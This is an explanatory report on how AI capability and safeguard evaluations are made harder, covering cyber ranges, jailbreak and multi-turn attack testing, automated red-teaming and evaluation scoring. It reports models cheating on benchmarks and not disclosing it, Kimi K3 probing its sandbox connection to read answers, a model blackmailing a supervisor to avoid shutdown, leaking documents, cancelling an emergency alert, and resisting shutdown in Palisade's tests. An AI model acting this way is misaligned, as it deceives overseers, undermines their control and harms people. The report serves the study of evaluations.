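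Success on an easy range doesn't show whether a model would succeed on a harder one. The Last Ones had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. AISI announced at the time that it would build defended ranges to find out. It also expected that undefended ranges would stop distinguishing between the strongest models. AISI published both reasons before anyone knew how Zero Energy would turn out.

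The same applies to tests of safeguards. AISI's testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested. A half-hour test that would have exposed the older model might therefore find nothing in the newer one, even though a determined attacker could keep trying for hours and get through.

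Real attackers have more than time. They use the internet, and they choose whichever route into a company suits them. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that AISI moved from adapting public capture-the-flag tasks to building its own ranges partly because the public tasks were unrealistic and poorly represented the monitoring that defenders carry out. In Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the evaluator defends controlled internet access on the same grounds as AISI. It describes a test of whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company to reach a confidential database. Irregular's partners, as well as its own staff, had identified this as an important risk to test. The demand for realism therefore came from both sides of the contract. (Irregular says that internet access was unintentional in the runs that reached real companies this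 summer.)

Attackers may also soon get a comparable model without safeguards. According to The Decoder, AISI estimates that models anyone can download are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking skill, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Users can remove the safeguards from such a model and run it where nobody can monitor it. For a government, this is a good reason to find out now what a closed model can do with its safeguards off. It is a weaker reason for a company to test a closed product it is about to buy, because that product's filters will stay on.

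### Proof, sales and publicity

The British government says openly that it wants harder tests so that AISI can track progress and help governments prepare. Engadget reports that after Zero Energy, the NCSC advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Results from The Last Ones alone would have supported that advice only weakly, because the simulated company had so few defences.

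There is less evidence that ordinary business customers demand harder tests. Irregular names OpenAI and Anthropic among users of its evaluations, but both are developers that need to know what their own models can do. A hospital or bank would plausibly want stronger proof before connecting an agent to its records, but this is an inference.

Some of the loudest calls for harder tests come from companies that sell them. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* says that recent models have mostly saturated existing task-based tests, even hard ones, and then introduces the company's own suite, which no tested model had solved. SpecterOps, which helped AISI build Zero Energy, advertises its *Cyber Ranges for AI* with a message of thanks from AISI and a claim of realism that other platforms "cannot match". AISI's figures confirm the saturation, but customers should be careful about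 letting the seller decide how elaborate the replacement needs to be, since a cheaper test may answer their question.

A hard test also makes a better news story. Engadget reported in its headline that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy "in five hours", but that was its fastest run, and the median run took about three times as long. Developers may welcome such coverage because a model that beats a government's hardest test looks impressive, even when the skill is breaking into networks. They may even commission hard tests to get it, though this is an inference and few companies would admit it. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) discusses the related charge that red teaming is "security theater" and that companies invoke it whenever people worry about AI. The charge fits a pattern in which a company acknowledges a concern and points to work already under way to address it, for which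 a test only needs to look demanding.

### Letting the defenders win

In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) provide the most direct evidence of pressure for easier tests. They interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or did closely related work, including employees of technology companies, outside contractors and university researchers. They recruited the first participants on social and professional networks and asked them to suggest others. They used the first two interviews to refine their questions, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. They labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes.

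One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the testers should let the defenders win. The boss thought this would avoid a lot of trouble later. The contractor also said that defenders usually outnumbered testers, and that in one government project six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers.

Another contractor's team attacked weather-forecasting software and got it to produce false disaster reports, to which the team added entertaining details. The leaders first thought the results could promote the product on social media. Then the testers found a way into the underlying system that the defenders couldn't close, and the furious leaders ordered them to stop. This documented case shows how quickly the publicity motive can disappear when a striking result becomes expensive.

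Timing explains much of this resistance. Eleven participants described testing that began only after the software was finished, and four said it sometimes came just before release. A serious finding at that stage means rebuilding something the company thought it had completed. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend testing throughout development, when the design can still change and acting on a finding takes less work.

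Rules can also make a test easier by reducing it to a checklist. At a social media company, four testers divided up a list of forbidden keywords and discussed only those words. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and by firms that monitor the internet. His team wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce any of them. A chatbot could pass this test and still give dangerous medical advice that contains none of the listed terms. Regulation can also weaken tests if it punishes only the worst offenders. An engineer at an online retailer said her company would avoid being the least compliant in the industry, but "we'll aim to be the second least", because regulators were unlikely to single it out.

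Some requests for harder tests have the same effect. A manager told the testers of the government chatbot to use their imagination and skip any attack already documented online, reasoning that the engineers would have fixed it. Skipping those attacks leaves the fixes untested, and Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found that basic techniques often work as well as sophisticated ones.

These interviews can't show how common such pressure is, because the participants all worked in one country, more than half had under a year's experience, and some were recruited by people who had already taken part. The interviews also leave out the bosses' side. But they do identify a plausible mechanism that doesn't depend on the country, which is that the people who commission the test also have to pay to fix whatever it finds.

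Customers also have good reasons to make a test easier or keep it limited. AISI's token limit results in underestimates of what the newest models can do, but it lets AISI compare them with older ones. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which made the attack less realistic but protected outsiders. Even a keyword list is a reasonable minimum check, since it is easy to run and anyone can repeat it after each update. These cases differ from the boss's hint mainly because AISI set its token limit as a general rule and published the limit's effect, while the boss gave the hint on the fifth day, to people who were already winning.

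### Forty-eight hours before release

Deadlines strengthen the pressure in both directions. Irregular says that its testing before a release typically involves at least thousands of simulations across several models, including the new one and an older one for comparison, with results usually due in about 48 to 72 hours. With so little time, a customer has good reason to prefer harder tests over saturated ones, which would use computing time without producing new information.

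The same deadline makes it difficult to run them well. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so an evaluator with 72 hours could run many copies at once but would not have time to correct a mistake in the setup and run a second batch. Someone also has to read the records, and one reader spending a minute on each of 5,000 simulations would need more than 83 hours. At that speed, the reader could easily miss some of the most important events. According to Irregular, the summer's incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Software can't yet do all the reading, because most monitoring tools flag the attacks that the model is supposed to carry out.

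A tight schedule probably favours short tasks that software can score, and a customer that has already announced a release date will probably be less keen on a test that might require a delay. This is an inference, as Irregular does not say that any customer asked for an easier test to meet a deadline. One of Ren and colleagues' participants, who tested an app for virtually trying on clothes and make-up, described a similar situation. Early results fell short of the standard for release on Apple's App Store, which put everyone under pressure, and colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides.

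### Paying testers to find more

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes common specifications for the most demanding kind of red teaming, to reward thorough discovery over minimal compliance. The proposal draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 industry leaders, government officials and other experts. These participants ranked it second among the priorities for cost-effectiveness, but not among the ten most important. This is the clearest sign that people outside the testing companies want a higher standard of proof, but it is the opinion of a small, selected group, and no regulator has to act on it.

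Three of the proposal's authors work for Irregular, a company that helped design the interviews. The paper discloses that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market. RAND, the research organisation that co-wrote the paper, had independent reviewers check whether this commercial interest had influenced the recommendations.

The specifications would be "adversary-calibrated", meaning that the expected attacker determines how hard the test should be. This would give the chatbot's testers a reason to go beyond their keyword list, and the wholesaler a reason to refuse an expensive simulation of a foreign intelligence service when its problem is forged invoices. Rewarding discovery needs some care, though, because if the wholesaler paid its evaluator for each forged invoice that got through, the evaluator could send 50 copies of the one that worked.

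## How are tests made harder, and what does each change do to the result?

Fifty copies of one successful forgery would raise the failure count, but the wholesaler would still learn about only one weakness. Evaluators have better ways to make a test harder. Each makes the result stronger evidence for some claims and weaker evidence for others, and each has drawbacks.

| Change | Claim it strengthens | Claim it weakens | Main cost |
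|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | The model can carry out a whole project alone | A precise estimate of its skill, because long tasks are few | Experts' time to build and score the tasks |
| Active defenders | The model could beat an organisation that fights back | A ranking of models, because defenders vary | Security staff or monitoring software |
| More attempts | The protections hold against a persistent attacker | An estimate of how often ordinary users see a failure | Computing and checking |
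| More computing time | The score is close to the model's best | A comparison with scores from smaller budgets | Money |
| Better tools | The score is close to the model's best | The model itself deserves the credit | Engineers' time |
| Longer conversations | The protections hold against gradual persuasion | An explanation of which message caused the failure | A human or simulated user, and long transcripts to judge |
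| Automated attackers | The protections hold against known attacks at scale | A skilled person would fail too | People to sort the findings |
| Disabled safeguards | The model has, or lacks, a dangerous skill | The public version would behave the same way | Stronger containment |
| Further training | Someone with a copy of the model could, or couldn't, make it dangerous | The released version would behave the same way | Data, computing and a riskier model to guard |
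| Network access | The model would do as well in real conditions | The model worked out the answer itself | Risk to outsiders |

### A harder task or a stronger attack

Longer tasks and active defenders make the model's job harder, so they tend to lower its score. More attempts, longer conversations and automated attackers put more pressure on a system's protections, so they tend to raise the attack success rate. A low success rate, such as 5 per cent, therefore means that a model attacking a cyber range is bad at hacking, but that a chatbot under attack is good at resisting.

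The remaining changes are mostly forms of elicitation, so they usually raise a capability score. Weak testing gives a low, reassuring number in tests of both capabilities and protections, because a poorly equipped model may fail at its task and a clumsy attacker may fail to break the protections.

Tests of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, show why a customer needs both kinds of result. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model performed significantly below the newest leading models. But its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with offensive hacking, including developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw), according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Any reassurance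 in these results comes from the model's limited skill and wouldn't apply to a more skilled Moonshot model with the same safeguards.

### Longer tasks and active defenders

METR's time horizons work like AISI's, but use a success rate of 50 per cent instead of 80. They refer to how long tasks take humans, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR is also running out of hard tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR estimated at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so METR had little evidence of the limit of the model's ability.

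METR made its tests harder by using longer tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and that some are more open-ended. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of these tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Short tasks with automatically checkable answers would probably have missed these weaknesses. However, the result now depends partly on the opinion of METR's staff, and on estimates of how long the longest tasks would take a person.

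Long tasks can also turn a small difference between models into a large difference in scores. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like the one in AISI's range The Last Ones, and a single failed step ends it. A model that completes each step 95 per cent of the time will finish 19 per cent of its attacks, while one that completes each step 98 per cent of the time will finish 52 per cent. Real agents can often retry a failed step, so these figures are only illustrative. The second model finishes nearly three times as many attacks, which would matter a great deal to a victim, but its success rate at each step is only three percentage points higher. It therefore helps that AISI reports the average number of completed steps as well as the number of completed attacks.

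Adding active defenders, which AISI's early ranges lacked, changes what a successful attack means. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), written at Pattern Labs (now Irregular), says a model's malicious code probably poses little danger to a monitored power plant if basic security software would catch it before it did any harm. The paper therefore suggests a threshold at which the model can move through a network with a high probability of escaping detection by standard security products.

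A failure against defenders is harder to interpret than a failure without them. The model may have lacked the skill to break in, or it may have broken in but lost its access because it was detected. Running the same range with the defences on and off would distinguish the two explanations. Human defenders also get better with practice, so the tenth model they face gets a harder test than the first. Monitoring software stays the same between runs, but a success against it is evidence only about that software and similar products.

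### More attempts

Repeating an attack raises the chance that it succeeds at least once. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *k* tries fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. An attack that works 5 per cent of the time has about a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 10 tries and about a 92 per cent chance in 50.

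The formula gives the wrong answer if an evaluator applies it to an average across different requests. If half of the harmful requests in a test succeed 10 per cent of the time and the other half never succeed, the average is 5 per cent per try. From that average, the formula predicts that 92 per cent of requests will succeed within 50 tries. The actual figure would be about 50 per cent, because nearly all of the first half would succeed and the rest never would. Evaluators should therefore repeat each request and report its results separately before they estimate what a persistent attacker could do.

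Attackers who learn from their failures do better than the formula for independent tries predicts. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revises its attack over several rounds. It succeeded in about 37 per cent of cases in the first round, more than 85 per cent within three rounds and nearly 100 per cent after ten. Three independent tries, each with a 37 per cent chance of success, would have succeeded in about 75 per cent of cases, so the revisions apparently helped.

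Attack success rates can't be compared directly when the tests allowed different numbers of tries. Suppose one developer reports that 92 per cent of attacks on its assistant succeeded within 50 tries, while a rival reports 67 per cent within 5 tries. If the tries were independent, the chance of success per try would be 5 per cent for the first assistant and 20 per cent for the rival's, so the rival's assistant would be four times as likely to fail on each try despite its lower reported rate.

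The choice of attacks matters as much as the number of tries. *AgentRedBench* (2026), a test of agents connected to workplace software such as email, started with 1,731 attack scenarios. Its developers kept only the 648 in which an attack had at least partly worked on Claude Haiku 4.5, and 215 of those reached the final test. Dropping the failures raises the success rate, so the paper treats its absolute rate as an upper bound and relies on the ranking of models instead. The ranking may also be skewed, because attacks selected for working on one model may succeed more often against that model and closely related ones than against others.

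To compare two attack success rates, a reader needs to know how many tries each goal received, whether the attacker could adapt, and how the evaluator picked the goals. The reader also needs to know whether each rate is the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of goals the attacker eventually achieved. A headline figure rarely comes with all of this information.

### More computing time and better tools

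A model with more computing time can explore more routes, check its work and recover from mistakes. On AISI's ranges, Claude Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected that a larger budget would raise its score. Its failure to finish a range within the limit was therefore weak evidence that it couldn't finish at all.

AISI's charts show how many steps each model had completed at each level of token use. Unlike a single score, this lets the reader compare models at the same budget and see whether a model has stopped improving. In its separate hacking tasks, AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens for the easier tasks and 50 million for the harder ones, so a model's success rates on the two sets reflect a difference in budget as well as in difficulty.

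Better tools can change a score by more than a new model does. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on a computer's command line. GPT-5.5 scored 88.0, and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 88.8 as a single model. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 91.9 when OpenAI let it pass parts of the work to subagents (helper agents). In a comparison of GPT-5.5 alone with GPT-5.6 Sol and its subagents, most of the apparent progress would come from the subagents.

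Whether the customer should include the helpers depends on the decision the test will inform. A government that wants to know what criminals could do should allow any tools that criminals could build or buy. A company choosing a model for its own software should test it inside that software, even if the score is lower.

Better elicitation often produces a high score without showing whether that score indicates danger. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that developers usually don't explain why their results, which often seem strong, indicate safety. Gekker and colleagues propose that the parties define success and set the dangerous level in advance.

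### Longer conversations

Many tests of safeguards send a model one harmful request and record whether it refuses. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) compares this method with attacks that develop over a conversation. Cisco, a network and security company, tested 15 models from five developers with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attack messages in 1,456 conversations. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives these success rates:

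| Model | Single prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

The longer test changes the models' ranking as well as their scores. GPT-5.4 resisted single prompts slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6, but Claude Opus 4.6 did better in conversations. Settings also affect the result. Grok's rate in conversations fell from 88.3 to 43.5 per cent when Cisco turned on the model's reasoning mode. Customers who rely on a published score need to check that it comes from the configuration they will use.

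Part of the increase probably comes from the attacker having more chances to succeed. Cisco's conversations averaged nearly five attack messages. If each message had an independent 2.7 per cent chance of success against GPT-5.4, at least one of five would succeed about 13 per cent of the time. The observed rate was almost twice that, which suggests that gradual persuasion also contributed. The estimate is rough because the conversations didn't just repeat the single prompts. Extra chances also can't explain why Amazon's three models did better in conversations, so the two tests must differ in content as well as length.

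Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) quotes Cisco's head of AI threat research, Amy Chang, who says that real adversaries won't stop at the first refusal. That is a good argument for testing multi-turn conversations, but single prompts are still useful because they take few resources, are easy to repeat, and better expose the weakness of a model like Nova Micro. Cisco has a commercial interest in its further conclusion that customers need protections outside the model.

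Anthropic made a similar case in a paper on 13 November 2026. Business Standard describes its example, in which a user wants help with a romance scam but claims to be looking for a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation shows that the user intends to target vulnerable people. Scoring each answer separately would miss this. Anthropic therefore recommends having another AI model play the user, so that each question can depend on the previous answer. It also recommends failing the tested model if any of its answers is inappropriate.

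Under this rule, the score depends partly on the length of the conversation. If each answer had an independent 1 per cent chance of being inappropriate, a model would fail 5 per cent of five-answer conversations and 18 per cent of twenty-answer ones. Developers who adopt Anthropic's method would need to agree on a length, or report the failure rate at several lengths, before anyone could compare their models.

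Anthropic also warns against measuring safety by refusals alone. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well, but it would fail a person who needed support. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company also wants tests to measure how often a model rejects harmless requests. The wholesaler mixed genuine invoices with its forgeries for the same reason. Without such a check, a developer could pass increasingly hard attack tests by making its model less useful.

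### Automated attackers

An automated attacker can do far more of this work than a person can. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), of the security company Dreadnode, describe an agent that takes a goal in ordinary language, chooses methods of attack, runs them and scores the answers. In a demonstration against Meta's Llama Scout model, it pursued 68 harmful goals and ran 674 attacks in about three hours. The paper reports a success rate of 85 per cent.

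That figure may include some refusals. It equals 573 "findings" out of 674 attacks, but the paper classes only 401 attacks as full successes and 20 as partial ones, and the other 253 as refusals. The totals match if 152 of the refusals also count as low-severity findings. If so, the model gave at least part of what the attacker wanted in about 62 per cent of attacks.

Each attack also included several trials. Dheekonda and colleagues count 7,727 in all, or 13 to 14 per finding. One method needed an average of 25.4 trials per goal, while the other two needed 9.4 and 8.6. The reported success rates for these methods are 96, 100 and 100 per cent, which can't average 85 per cent, so they presumably use a different denominator. Comparisons with another company's result should start from the trials and the full successes.

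The target, Llama Scout, was also fairly easy. It is a mid-sized model from April 2025, so the result reveals little about today's leading models, according to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*. A single model from Moonshot's Kimi family wrote the attacks and judged the answers, so a mistaken idea of what counts as harmful could have affected both. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the team chose the Kimi model because more cautious models sometimes refused to help build attacks. Such refusals could leave the most dangerous subjects the least tested. The three hours covered a limited set of methods and goals, and Dheekonda and colleagues say a full assessment takes days.

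Nobody formally compared the agent with expert testers. Dheekonda believes skilled people are still better at long chains of reasoning, deception that depends on context, and attacks with few precedents. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, an earlier study (2025) of a Dreadnode competition platform, compared automated and manual attempts. It covered 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges and found success rates of 69.5 per cent for automated attempts and 47.6 per cent for manual ones. But only 5.2 per cent of attacks used automation, and the participants chose when to use it. Some may have written a program only after finding a promising approach by hand, which would make automation look better than it is.

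The evidence supports using automated attackers for broad coverage and for repeating old attacks after each update, but not as a replacement for people. The Llama Scout run produced 232 findings that the software rated critical, and someone still had to decide which mattered for a real product. A company that buys such a tool without paying for this sorting may get a longer report but no better idea of what to fix.

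### Disabled safeguards, further training and network access

If evaluators disable a model's safeguards, the filters can't be the reason for a low capability score, but a high score is only weak evidence about the public version. UK AISI ran its summer cyber tests with filters disabled and live internet access, and says that the public doesn't get models under those conditions. To estimate the risk from the public version, evaluators also have to find out how hard it is to get past the filters.

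Evaluators can also make a test harder with further training, which changes the model itself. They can train a model to stop refusing, or give it extra practice in the skill under test. This is a reasonable imitation of an attacker who has downloaded or stolen the model, but not of a customer who uses it through the developer's website and can't retrain it. If the retrained model succeeds, the evaluator must also determine whether the model already had the ability or gained it from the new training data. The worst-case version of this test matters most where a real trial would be too dangerous.

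Network access makes it harder to tell which ability the evaluator has measured. In an example from Gekker and colleagues, a model has to find a weakness in a piece of code. With internet access, it may look up a published description of the weakness, in which case the test measures how well it uses other people's discoveries. Without internet access, it has to find the weakness itself unless it remembers it from its training, but the test is less realistic because a real attacker would be online. A government worried about new kinds of attack would learn more from an offline test with code the model hasn't seen, while one worried about criminals reusing known weaknesses would learn more from the online test, provided the evaluator could protect outsiders.

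### When the scoring decides the result

A network connection can badly distort a test score. *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026) describes a case from August, when Frontier Security, a US company, was testing Kimi K3's defensive security skills with AISI's benchmark software. The test environment blocked most of the web but allowed connections to sites that supply software packages. The permitted sites included GitHub, where the benchmark's developers had published the benchmark and its solutions. Kimi K3 probed its connection, downloaded the benchmark and read the answer from the disk.

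The Next Web (2026) described this on 7 August as an escape to the open internet. Frontier clarified the next day that the model never had unrestricted access, and ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* calls it a failure of the benchmark's integrity. That description seems more accurate, because Kimi K3 used a connection that the environment permitted. If Frontier had checked only the final answer, it would have recorded a success. Other models with the same connection may have found the same shortcut, but we can't tell from one run how many published scores this has affected.

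Such shortcuts are common. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal by an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. AISI checked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all of them tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats these as minimum figures because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts. When asked, the models often failed to report what they had done. AISI therefore has people read the transcripts before it publishes a capability score, which slows the work.

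GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR couldn't settle on a score. When METR (2026) tested the model in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave a 50 per cent time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

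Counting cheating as failure, counting it as success and discarding the attempt each measure something slightly different. A company that wants working software should count cheating as failure, because the model hasn't done the job. But this may underestimate the model's skill, since it might have been able to solve the task properly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it avoided. Discarding the attempt removes evidence unevenly if models cheat more on some tasks than on others. For a government studying hacking, breaking into the test software may be evidence of skill, though it isn't evidence that the model can complete a 270-hour programming project.

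METR considered none of its three figures robust, but still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and hadn't reached OpenAI's highest capability threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this mainly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR's own long tasks, which were supposed to provide independent evidence, contributed little to the decision. OpenAI also had the right to approve the text, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

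## When does a hard scenario stop being evidence about the real world?

METR didn't design its tasks to make GPT-5.6 Sol cheat, but other evaluators deliberately write scenarios in which a model can protect itself or reach its goal only by doing something wrong. Defenders say that a failure shows the behaviour is possible. Critics reply that if testers revise a scenario until the model fails, the result mostly reflects how persistent the testers were.

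Much of the dispute comes from confusing possibility with frequency. A single well-documented case of blackmail shows that a model can blackmail someone. Estimating how often it would do so in ordinary use requires a sample of ordinary situations, and a scenario written to corner the model doesn't belong in that sample.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

The best-known example is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, from June 2025. In its central experiment, as Thorstad (2026) describes it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Claude 4 could read a fictional company's emails, which revealed that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and that he was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

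Aengus Lynch, a co-author of the study, wrote that he went through hundreds of prompts to get Claude to resort to blackmail. His post is quoted in the forum discussion *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* Each added detail removed another alternative to blackmail. The chief executive was unreachable, employees had already failed to change the chief technology officer's mind, and the deadline for the replacement was close.

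The study also varied the model's goal and the threat. The programmer Simon Willison notes that in some versions the model's primary goal was to serve American interests, and it was due to be replaced by a model that fitted its values less well. According to Lynch, either a conflict of goals or a threat of replacement was enough to produce harmful behaviour. In another scenario, models leaked confidential documents to a rival company, and in a third they cancelled an emergency alert that could have saved an executive trapped in a server room. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, a later replication, puts the blackmail rates for leading models at 80 to 96 per cent.

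These percentages are the share of runs of a finished scenario that ended in blackmail, not the share of office situations in which a model would blackmail somebody. Suppose a model would misbehave in only 1 per cent of the scenarios that a tester might write. A tester who tried 300 of them at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that produced misbehaviour, and would probably find one sooner by revising each scenario after it failed. The tester could then run that scenario a hundred times and report a very high rate, which would be accurate only for that scenario.

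The objection about persistence has a limit, though. Lynch says that prompts tuned on Claude 3.5 Sonnet also produced blackmail, unchanged, in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and DeepSeek R1, so the researchers hadn't just found a quirk of one model. A LessWrong essay, *contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, treats this consistency as evidence that the phenomenon is real. That is reasonable, but the consistency may just come from similar training data. The essay itself describes language models as simulators of text, and models that learned from much the same stories may all continue a plot about an affair and a deadline in the same way.

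The essay defends contrived tests as a way to find out which conditions lead to which actions, without claiming that blackmail is typical. It also suggests measuring how long people take to elicit the behaviour. This would turn the critics' complaint into a useful result, because behaviour that takes a tester ten minutes to elicit is more worrying than behaviour that takes several weeks.

The replication covered seven smaller models. Gemma 3 12B used blackmail in 28 per cent of runs, Ministral 8B in 18 per cent and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B in only 3 per cent, while three models never did. The behaviour therefore isn't confined to the largest models, but its frequency seems to depend heavily on how developers trained each model.

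Results also depend on the prompt's wording. Ministral's rate rose when the researchers added three permissive lines, which told it to use all available information, "including personal information", to achieve its goals. A careless customer might write something similar, so a failure that depends on wording could still occur in real use. Wording can also reduce harmful behavior. In *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, three leading models' rates fell by 18 to 49 percentage points when their instructions stated a higher probability of an audit.

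Lynch attributed the absence of such cases in real use to the limits on agents at the time. Many could read emails but not send them, or needed a person's approval to act. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that developers have since given agents more freedom. They cite an agent that published a personal attack on a maintainer of the software library matplotlib to make him reverse his rejection of its code. The case shows that an agent can try to coerce a real person without a researcher having set up the situation, but a single case can't show how often this happens.

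### The shutdown experiments

Palisade Research ran a much simpler test in 2025, giving models a list of maths problems and a command that fetched the next one. Partway through, the model received a message that its next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable of the thirteen models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

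Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because Palisade had told the models to complete the task and given them no reason to see shutdown as more than an interruption. The results changed a great deal with the instructions. When Palisade told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When Palisade explained that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent. It dropped to 2 per cent when the instructions put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

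In Google DeepMind's reply, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested whether the models were simply unsure which instruction took priority. They built a similar test from Palisade's published transcripts and ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| The instructions don't mention shutdown | 7% |
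| The instructions warn of a possible shutdown and tell Gemini to allow it | 84% |
| The instructions put shutdown above everything else and explain how to comply | 100% |
| As above, and a newer model will replace Gemini, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after Gemini has submitted its answers | 100% |

If Gemini had a strong survival drive, it should have resisted when threatened with being wiped and replaced, but it complied every time. The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, in tests of 500 runs. Google DeepMind acknowledges that resistance might reappear in a larger sample or a modified test.

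Google DeepMind counted anything except an immediate request for the next task as non-compliance, including attempts to save work or submit answers early. The 7 per cent compliance rate therefore doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 per cent of runs. Palisade counted only successful resistance, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Some of Gemini's apparent resistance was also an attempt to obey, because it sometimes made no request in the belief that this was how to accept the shutdown. This is why the clearer instructions told it to keep requesting tasks.

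Palisade agrees with some of this. One of its researchers replied that the group never claimed to have found a survival drive, and that it too thinks the models resisted largely to finish the task. Palisade also points out that some models still resisted under its own instruction giving shutdown top priority. It adds that anyone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes a given behaviour, so the objection about persistence applies to debunkers too. Palisade says it got its own first result on about the second attempt.

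People still disagree about what it means when a model resists shutdown to complete a task. In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, a critic argues that a model doesn't need a survival instinct to cause trouble, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. The critic accepts that an explicit instruction may outweigh that reasoning today, but says nobody can write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. The reply is that obedience and narrow reasoning about the task are enough to explain the results.

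The experiments support the practical worry that a capable agent may disable a control because its instructions conflict. They give little support to the idea that models value their own survival. Google DeepMind classes such conflicts as a risk of accidents. A customer can reduce the risk by stating which instruction takes priority, though a first attempt at such wording may fail, as Grok 4's 72 per cent result shows.

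Thorstad is more sceptical because the resistance caused no significant harm, a single task can't support a broad conclusion, and the problem lay largely with Grok 4. The point about Grok 4 holds only when the instructions tell models to comply, since o3 and GPT-5 also resisted most of the time without that instruction.

### Four criticisms from "Lessons from a Chimp"

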